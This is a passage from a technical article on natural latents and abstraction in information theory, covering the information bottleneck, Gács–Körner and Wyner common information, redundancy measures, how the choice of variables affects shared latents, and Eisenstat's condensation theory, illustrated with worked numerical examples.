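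The bottleneck recovers this vote without being given it, but only over a range of β. From about 1.1 to about 10, the best summary of a block is almost exactly its majority vote, in either direction. At much larger β, the summary is the number of ones in the block. Nine ones favor B = 1 by odds of 387 million to one and eight ones by 4.8 million to one, so the two counts give slightly different forecasts and the strict merging rule keeps them separate. The counts are mostly noise, and an observer of one block is missing 1.76 bits of the other block's count, more than with single copies. As with the magnet, getting the shared feature requires discarding a little information.

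*Abstractions as Redundant Information* tests for shared information by repeatedly discarding one variable and redrawing it at random given the others. If the variables are a coin toss and a perfect written record of it, the result is never lost, because each variable can be restored from the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, the original value is lost in about one round in five, and almost no information about it remains after 100 rounds. As in the telephone theorem, only exact constraints survive indefinitely, but approximate ones can last a long time. With two blocks of nine copies, for example, the majority vote still has a correlation of about 0.7 with its starting value after 100 redraws.

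### Common information

Gács and Körner's quantity is the size of the largest variable that one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone. To find this variable, one can draw a graph with a dot on the left for every value of X₁, a dot on the right for every value of X₂, and a line joining each pair of values that can occur together. The variable is the label of the connected piece that contains the actual pair. For exact copies of a bit, the graph has two pieces, 0–0 and 1–1. Any noise joins them into one, which is why the quantity was zero for the noisy telephone line.

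*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that erasing a few improbable lines can split such a drawing into large pieces again. For the blocks of nine, erasing the pairs whose votes disagree removes 0.18 percent of the probability and leaves two equal halves.

Wyner's quantity, the least information about the pair that a mediator can carry, approaches the mutual information from above:

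| Variables | Gács–Körner, bits | Mutual information, bits | Wyner, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| single noisy copies | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| blocks of nine noisy copies | 0 | 0.99 | between 0.99 and 1 |

Wang and colleagues show that if either outer quantity equals the mutual information, so does the other, and that this happens exactly when each minimal sufficient statistic determines the other. An exact natural latent requires the three columns to match, and this result means they match exactly when the two bottleneck directions do.

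In the approximate case, the gap between Wyner's quantity and the mutual information is useful because it equals the smallest total redundancy error, in the looser stochastic sense, of any latent that mediates exactly. The gap is 0.42 bits for the single noisy copies and at most 0.009 bits for the blocks of nine. Wyner's quantity also changes smoothly as the probabilities change, whereas Gács and Körner's can jump, so Wyner's is a much better guide to whether two variables nearly have a natural latent.

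Wang and colleagues needed these facts for cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to generate a correlated pair of results, one each, by exchanging messages over an error-free line, and neither may learn more about the other's result than their own result reveals. If the pair has an exact natural latent Λ, they can choose Λ openly and then add their private details separately. They can't generate two noisy copies of B under this rule. If they announced B and then each added noise, Alice would know B exactly, which would tell her more about Bob's copy than her own copy does.

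Jointly Gaussian variables with imperfect correlation never have an informative exact natural latent, but the bottleneck still picks out matching features whether it compresses X₁ to predict X₂ or X₂ to predict X₁. Any such pair of vectors splits into matched components, each with its own correlation ρ. The bottleneck adds a component at β = 1/ρ², and ρ is the same in both directions, so both add matching components in the same order. The *Introduction* to a series of posts on Gaussian natural latents reports that the best approximate natural latent also keeps the strongly correlated components and drops the weak ones entirely. Observers of X₁ and X₂ would then track the same features, with somewhat different values for each.

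### A light with two switches

A staircase light has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. Let X₁ and X₂ be the switch positions, independent and equally likely to be up or down, and let Y be the state of the light, which is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂.

With Y as the relevance variable, the bottleneck compresses the pair (X₁, X₂) by sorting its four combinations into "same" and "different", and it keeps this bit at every β above 1. The summary predicts the light perfectly, so it is as useful as an abstraction can be.

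The three variables share no redundant information. Knowing one switch leaves the light at even odds, and knowing the light leaves each switch at even odds, so every pair of variables is independent. A latent computable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must therefore be a constant. A constant does not mediate between the variables, because their separate entropies sum to 3 bits, while their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

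The example also shows why comparing pairs is not enough for more than two variables. Within each pair, the minimal sufficient statistic of one variable for the other is a constant, so all the statistics agree, yet there is no natural latent. The right test compresses each variable with all the others together as Y. If the resulting statistics coincide, their common value is a natural latent. Here they don't, because all of X₁ is relevant to X₂ and the light together, and all of X₂ is relevant to X₁ and the light together.

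An earlier presentation of *Natural Latents* uses a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one variable is left out. Under this condition the staircase does have a natural latent, because any two of the three variables determine the third. But that latent is the complete state of the staircase, so it abstracts nothing away. The light alone still fails, because the switch positions are perfectly correlated given the state of the light.

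Even so, the bottleneck succeeds partly because its user put both switches into X, not just because of the choice of Y. If we treat the pair of switches as one variable and the light as the other, each variable determines whether the light is on, and the light is an exact natural latent. The derivation above then applies, and the two methods agree.

### Every part as a relevance variable

Approximate natural latents have two kinds of error to trade off, and a search for them needs a single score. In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C proposes adding up the information that Λ carries about each variable, Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ). The claim is that, for a given entropy of Λ, the latent with the largest sum has the smallest mediation error and the smallest redundancy errors. Two identities make this checkable:

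- The redundancy errors add up to n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).
- The mediation error is TC − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) + I(X;Λ), where X stands for all the variables together and TC, the total correlation, is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

The redundancy half follows because, at a fixed H(Λ), a larger sum means smaller errors. The mediation half also requires a fixed I(X;Λ). The proof fixes it by setting I(X;Λ) equal to H(Λ), which is true only if Λ is a function of the variables.

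The claim can fail when the latent is not a function of the copies, as the noisy copies show. The hidden bit B is not a function of them, since it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they disagree. B has 1 bit of entropy and mediates exactly between the copies, so the claim would imply that no 1-bit latent beats it. But B carries 0.53 bits about each copy, for a sum of 1.06, while X₁ carries 1 bit about itself and 0.32 about X₂, for a sum of 1.32.

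The claim holds for latents that are functions of the data and have the specified entropy. It extends to random latents if we fix I(X;Λ) instead of H(Λ) and use the stochastic redundancy errors. B carries 0.74 bits about the two copies together, and a version of X₁ blurred until it also carries 0.74 bits has a sum of only about 1.00.

Maximizing this sum is itself a bottleneck problem. Let X be all the variables together, and let Y be one of them picked at random, along with a note of which one it is. The information that T carries about Y is then the average of I(T;Xᵢ). With the entropy H(T) as the penalty, this is the problem in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016), which uses H(T) to measure the resources needed to store a summary rather than transmit it. The resulting encoder is deterministic and gives each x the label t with the largest value of log p(t)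 − β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]. When X is one noisy copy and Y is the other, this encoder jumps from an empty summary to the whole bit at β = 3.13, whereas the ordinary bottleneck starts to keep a blurred version at β = 2.44.

With the ordinary cost I(T;X), the random-part version shows directly how β relates to redundancy. Suppose there are ten notebooks, and each toss is independent of the others and appears in some number m of them. A toss in m notebooks enters the summary at β = 10/m:

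| Notebooks that list the toss | β at which it enters |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

Here β sets how widely a fact must be shared among the parts before the summary keeps it. If every toss is either shared by all ten notebooks or private to one, any β between 1 and 10 gives exactly the natural latent, without anyone naming a task. This is the closest the bottleneck comes to a definition without a relevance variable, though one still has to list the parts and decide how often to pick each. In the staircase example, where the parts are the two switches and the light, the summary jumps from nothing to the complete state at β = 2 and never isolates the light.

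### Redundancy with a target

One can also require redundancy while keeping a chosen target. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, does this with the redundancy bottleneck, where the sources X₁, …, Xₙ might be brain regions and the target Y a stimulus. The method picks a source at random and produces a summary Q of its value. It maximizes I(Q;Y|S), the information Q carries about Y given the source's identity S, subject to I(Q;S|Y) ≤ R, which limits the information Q carries about the source's identity given Y to R bits.

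At R = 0, Q can contain only what someone could produce from each source alone by adding noise. Suppose one source reports a fair bit with a 10 percent error rate and another with a 20 percent error rate. Randomly flipping the better source's report one time in eight raises its error rate to 20 percent, so all 0.28 bits that the worse source carries count as redundant.

Kolchinsky added a second source with a 10 percent error rate and a fourth that was pure noise. The strict redundancy fell to zero because the noise carries no useful information. With up to about 0.1 bits of leakage allowed, the average prediction rose to 0.335 bits. The two best sources contributed equally throughout, and the source with a 20 percent error rate matched them until it reached its limit of 0.28 bits. The method can therefore identify which sources carry the same information without testing every combination.

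Allowing some leakage also removes a discontinuity. When Y is a copy of two bits, their strict redundancy about Y is 1 bit if they always agree, but it drops to 0 if there is even a slight chance that they disagree. If R = 0.01 bits of leakage is allowed, the redundancy declines smoothly as that chance rises from zero.

This kind of redundancy differs from the redundancy of natural latents. Kolchinsky's measure depends on how well each source predicts Y, not on whether the sources agree each time. If B is the target, the two noisy copies share all 0.53 bits by this measure, even though they disagree 18 percent of the time. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) describes an older measure from Griffith and colleagues, which is the information about the target in the largest variable that one can compute from every source. For the same two copies, it is 0. Two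 observers who want to know whether they hold the same abstraction need something closer to the older measure, though with some tolerance for noise.

Having a target doesn't help in the staircase example either. With the switches as separate sources and the light as Y, the redundancy bottleneck extracts no information about the light at any allowed level of leakage, because neither switch alone carries any.

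## Two particles: natural latents depend on how the world is divided into parts

The same staircase had no natural latent when its two switches counted as separate parts, but it had one, the light, when they counted as a single part. Lang, Chan and Jenner raised this dependence on the choice of parts as a general objection to the mathematical definitions of natural abstraction that Wentworth had proposed by 2023. Redrawing one variable at a time requires a list of variables, the telephone theorem requires a chain of layers, and a latent can make variables independent only once the variables are specified. Lang, Chan and Jenner considered copying a variable and merging several into one, but their most interesting example was a change of coordinates for two particles.

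### One pair of particles, two descriptions

Suppose two particles of equal mass move along a line, perhaps joined by a weak spring. Their positions, A and B, are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have correlation 0.9, so they share −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits of information.

A physicist might instead describe the pair by its center of mass, C = (A + B)/2, and its separation, D = A − B. This description loses no information, because A = C + D/2 and B = C − D/2. The covariance of C and D is half the difference between the variances of A and B, which is zero because those variances are equal. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so C and D share no information.

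The natural latent depends on which variables describe the particles. One can write each of the positions A and B as a common component Z plus private noise that makes up a tenth of the position's variance. A and B are independent given Z, and either position alone gives 1.66 of the 2.12 bits that both together give about Z. Z is therefore an approximate natural latent over the positions, in the looser stochastic sense. For C and D, the only exact natural latent is a constant.

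The best estimate of Z from the two positions is proportional to C. The information about where the pair is, which both parts used to carry, is therefore still present, but in only one part.

There are also descriptions in between. If we plot A against B, the likely positions form a cloud stretched along the diagonal, and we can turn the axes by any angle:

| Angle by which the axes turn | Bits shared by the two coordinates |
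|---|---|
| 0° (the two positions) | 1.20 |
| 22.5° | 0.82 |
| 35° | 0.29 |
| 45° (center of mass and separation, up to scale) | 0 |

The example doesn't require exactly equal masses. If one particle is three times as heavy as the other, the center of mass and the separation share about 0.01 bits of information. Lang and colleagues point out that physicists often use both descriptions, and that it is unclear which variables are the right ones.

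### How much a new description can change

The same can be done with any two quantities A and B that have a joint probability density. The re-description keeps A and replaces B with its percentile in the distribution of B given A. A and the percentile together determine B, so again nothing is lost. The percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 whatever A is, so it is independent of A. For the particles, this amounts to recording A and how far B lies from the best guess based on A. Therefore, no informative latent over two such quantities stays natural under every possible re-description.

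Data compression is designed to remove shared information. *Natural Latents* gives the example of a photograph of a bike, where any small patch of the bike reveals its color. Suppose a file stores the first patch and then only the change from each patch to the next. If the bike is a uniform red, the first entry contains the color and all the others are zero. Natural latents can exist only in a description that still contains repetition. In an ideally compressed file, the bits would look like independent fair coin tosses, so no two stretches of the file would share any information.

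Copying a part has the opposite effect. The two notebooks from earlier each list 10 shared tosses and 10 private ones. If someone photocopies the first notebook and counts the photocopy as a third part, a mediator must contain all 20 tosses in that notebook, since the notebook and its photocopy agree on every one. But the second notebook has only 10 of them, so no exact natural latent exists any more. Under the weaker redundancy condition, which leaves out one part at a time, a natural latent does exist. It contains all 20 tosses, including the 10 that used to be private.

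That answer is reasonable if the photocopy is a real object, because the private tosses are then recorded twice. But the mathematics gives the same answer if someone accidentally lists the first notebook twice.

### What the bottleneck does not depend on

Now let X be the position A and let Y be the position B. The bottleneck gives the same result under any invertible re-description of X alone or of Y alone:

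- Relabeling X changes nothing because, as with the coin record, the forecasts stay the same.
- Relabeling Y changes nothing because it only reorders the terms in the divergence between two forecasts. If Y is continuous and the new scale stretches some regions, the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels.

For example, if we replace both positions with their cubes, the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.83, but the cubes still share 1.2 bits of information, and the summary still starts to keep information at β = 1.23. Changing the scale of one part doesn't affect natural latents either, because their error terms depend on the information each part provides, which stays the same.

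The two methods differ when X contains both particles and Y lies outside the pair, such as the reading of a distant instrument. Switching to center of mass and separation then only re-describes X in an invertible way, so the bottleneck has the advantage that its summary contains exactly the same information as before. The natural latent over the two particles is roughly "where the pair is", but the natural latent over center of mass and separation contains nothing.

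However, the bottleneck depends on Y. With X still the whole pair, the large-β summary is A if Y is the first position, B if Y is the second, and C if Y is the center of mass. Natural latents over the two positions don't require choosing a Y.

The bottleneck is as sensitive to the division into X and Y as natural latents are to the division into parts. If X is the center of mass and Y is the separation, the summary is empty at every β.

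| Change | Bottleneck | Natural latent over the two particles |
|---|---|---|
| new description of each variable or part on its own | no effect | no effect |
| new joint description of the particles, with Y outside the pair | no effect | can change it |
| different choice of Y | can change it | there is no Y |
| new description that mixes X with Y, or one part with the other | can change it | can change it |

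With two parts, both the information bottleneck and natural latents require dividing the world, but only the bottleneck requires choosing which part to compress.

### Does physics supply the parts?

Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division into parts, because physical influences are local. On this view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart, and an evolving creature's senses would not normally mix them either. The remaining choice is how to describe each patch, which has no effect on the latent. For the definition based on redrawing variables, Wentworth added that one should redraw small groups of variables together, so that two tightly coupled neighbors do not count as redundant by themselves.

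Jenner was tentatively skeptical, because describing many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, even though each of those quantities depends on the position of every particle. Wentworth must therefore have a narrower idea of a reasonable description than "whatever physicists might want to use". Jenner also doubted that local changes are always harmless, because many small changes to overlapping neighborhoods can add up to a change that involves every particle.

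A random walk shows how this can happen. Somebody takes 1,000 steps, each forward or backward with equal probability, and we list them. We then go down the list from the second entry, adding to each entry the current value of the one before it. Each addition involves only two neighboring entries, but the final list gives the walker's position after each step. Both lists are sensible descriptions of the walk, but the steps are independent, while the 500th and 1,000th positions share about half a bit of information.

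Wentworth's argument about the senses seems stronger than the argument about physics alone. A physicist who calculates with a center of mass first saw the particles by light that came from each of them separately. Some instruments do mix signals from distant places, such as an MRI scanner, where each raw reading combines signals from a whole slice of the body. But software converts the readings into an ordinary picture before a doctor looks at them, which suggests that people, at least, prefer local descriptions. It is harder to say what a mind that learned directly from the raw readings would prefer.

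Physicists who study quantum mechanics have met the same problem. Jess Riedel, who works on a mathematical definition of the branches of a quantum wavefunction, described the parallel in a comment on the review by Lang and colleagues. Riedel's approach draws on quantum Darwinism, a research program of Wojciech Zurek and collaborators. Its central idea is that some facts about a quantum system leave copies in many separate parts of the surroundings. Many observers can then learn the same fact from different parts, which would explain why they agree on it. (The name refers to the copying and has nothing to do with mutation.)

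These definitions also depend on what counts as a separate part. Riedel and several other researchers use spatial locality to define the parts. They require the branches to stay the same under any operation on a single patch of space, but allow them to change under operations that mix patches. Wentworth's rule is nearly the same. The agreement shows that locality is a sensible place to look, but it isn't independent evidence that locality is sufficient, since both rules address the same difficulty.

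Much of this dispute is settled by proofs that re-describing each part separately can't change a natural latent, and that mixing the parts can create or destroy one. But we need evidence from physics to show that the world has a preferred division, and evidence about minds to show that different minds would use it. Even if we divide the world into local patches, we still have to choose their sizes and edges, and those choices mattered for the toaster and the air beside it.

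The theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way, but they need only one pair of parts in common for the theorem to apply to that pair. They can disagree about all their other observations.

Some latents hardly depend on the division. The atoms of a warm crystal vibrate, and one can describe the vibration chunk by chunk or as a set of waves that each span the whole crystal. The waves mix distant patches as thoroughly as a center of mass does. But in the simplest model of a crystal, the energies of the waves are independent given the temperature, and a large batch of waves gives as precise an estimate of the temperature as a chunk with a similar number of atoms. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent under both descriptions, so two minds that divided the crystal in these different ways would both have reason to track it.

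### Choosing what two views share

Contrastive learning is a practical counterpart in machine learning. It trains a neural network to recognize that two views of the same picture belong together. The network can do this only with information that both views contain.

For example, suppose each picture combines three independent ingredients: a handwritten digit, the digit's position, and a background photograph. The training's designer can choose which ingredients the two views share. If the views share only the digit, training encourages the network to learn about digits but not backgrounds. If they share only the background, the reverse is true. If they share all three, the network can match the views by whichever ingredient is easiest to recognize, and it may not learn the others.

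Here the designer changes what the two parts contain, whereas the particle example changed only how they were described. In both cases, the shared information depends on how someone constructs the two parts, even without labels or a stated task. Designers usually make the two parts, called views, by cropping or recoloring a photograph. Training on recolored copies does little to make a network encode color. Missing color information is harmless for telling cars from trucks but bad for judging whether fruit is ripe.

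### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) replaces the single latent with a family of latents. It starts from a list of "given variables" and allows one latent for each subset of the list. Each latent helps reconstruct the given variables in its subset, and the latents whose subsets include a given variable must together determine it exactly.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, cat or dog for animals, and hammer or saw for tools. The three words together have 4 bits of entropy, 1 for the topic and 1 for each choice of word. Somebody may ask about any subset of the words, and answering requires reading every latent whose subset overlaps the question. The cost is the number of bits read:

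| How the information is stored | Cost of words 1 and 2 | Cost of all three words |
|---|---|---|
| each word separately, in full | 4 | 6 |
| topic stored for words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 5 |
| topic stored for all three words | 3 | 4 |
| lowest possible cost (the entropy) | 3 | 4 |

The first method stores the topic three times, so answering a question about several words means reading it repeatedly. The second stores it once for words 2 and 3 and again inside word 1. The third needs the fewest possible bits for every question, and Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. The full theory counts only the bits of a latent that the latents for larger subsets don't already supply.

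Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares this to an information desk. A clerk has to fetch every reference book with a tag that matches any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the pile small. Putting differential equations in their own book helps if visitors often ask about both fluids and populations. Ordinary compression would minimize the size of the entire library, even if that meant scrambling the subjects together.

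Eisenstat proved that in any two perfect condensations of the same given variables, the latents for a subset of those variables and for all larger subsets containing it, taken together, have the same information. An approximate version covers nearly perfect condensations.

Gillen and Chiang show how to convert between this theory and natural latents. An approximate natural latent becomes an approximate condensation if one assigns it to the full list of variables and adds a latent for each variable's remaining details. Conversely, all the latents that apply to more than one variable together form a natural latent under the weaker redundancy condition. They meet the stronger condition when almost no information is shared by only some of the variables.

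Condensation can therefore describe worlds where a single natural latent fails. When ten notebooks each list some of the same tosses, the bottleneck that predicts a randomly chosen notebook sorts the tosses by how many notebooks list them. Condensation assigns each toss to exactly the notebooks that list it.

Condensation still takes the division into variables as given. The matching theorem applies only to two condensations of the same list of variables, and the particles would have a topic-like common latent under one list and none under the other. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" for the given variables partly because splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Eisenstat apparently wants to explain agreement between agents without assuming that there is one correct way to represent the world. But once the variables are fixed,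 the current mathematics does determine a correct set of latents when a perfect condensation exists.

Demski suggests thinking of the given variables as questions that interest us, which makes them similar to relevance variables. But condensation uses the whole list at once, so no single question determines what is kept. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) adds that two agents need to agree only that the given variables exist and may disagree about their values.

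The same article describes a case where grouping variables changes which latents are worthwhile. In the algorithmic version of condensation, each given variable is a string of bits, scored by the length of the text that describes it. Suppose each string is a single toss of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Recording one toss takes at least one bit, however predictable the toss is, so knowing the coin's bias doesn't shorten the description, and the bias isn't a worthwhile latent. If each string instead contains 1,000 tosses, knowing the bias shortens the description to roughly 469 bits, and the bias becomes a worthwhile latent. Demski considers this a blemish and suggests allowing symbols of different lengths, so that a likely outcome can take less than one bit.

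Kirchner tried the theory on text, treating the word at each position as a given variable, which Kirchner calls "a choice I'm making, not something the theory demands". Kirchner extracted features from the internal activity of the language model GPT-2 small and measured whether storing them for several positions at once saved any bits. It did on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories. The best feature from one extraction method responded to "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about every position.

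On random stretches of web text, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. Kirchner doesn't conclude from this that ordinary text has no shared concepts, because random stretches begin in the middle of sentences, so the third position has no consistent role. Kirchner suspects that phrases or clauses would work better as the given variables, but nobody has yet tested that with this method. The experiments also didn't test whether two good condensations of the same text agree, which is the claim that matters most for natural abstractions.

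Even with a fixed list, two agents' latents may agree only loosely. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers the positions of a random walk. The position halfway through the walk makes the earlier and later positions independent of each other, so it is a good latent for the whole walk, and one can split each half in the same way. But a position somewhat before or after the midpoint would work just as well. Two agents who cut the walk at different points get latents that don't match one to one. At most, one can expect a few of one agent's latents to nearly determine each of the other's. Suppose Alice cuts a 1,000-step walk at step 500, while Bob's nearest cuts are at steps 490 and 520. Before the walk, the typical uncertainty about the position at step 500 is roughly 22 steps. Knowing Bob's two latents reduces it to fewer than 3.

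Eisenstat expects similar trouble with a magnet near its critical temperature, which has no clean gap between scales. One proposed remedy lets the theorist specify which sets of observations are nearly as informative as others. For example, one can infer the shape of a region better from the colors at scattered points than from the colors at the same number of points bunched together. This brings distance back in as an extra input, and Eisenstat writes that it would be more satisfying if the theorist's choice were approximately unique.
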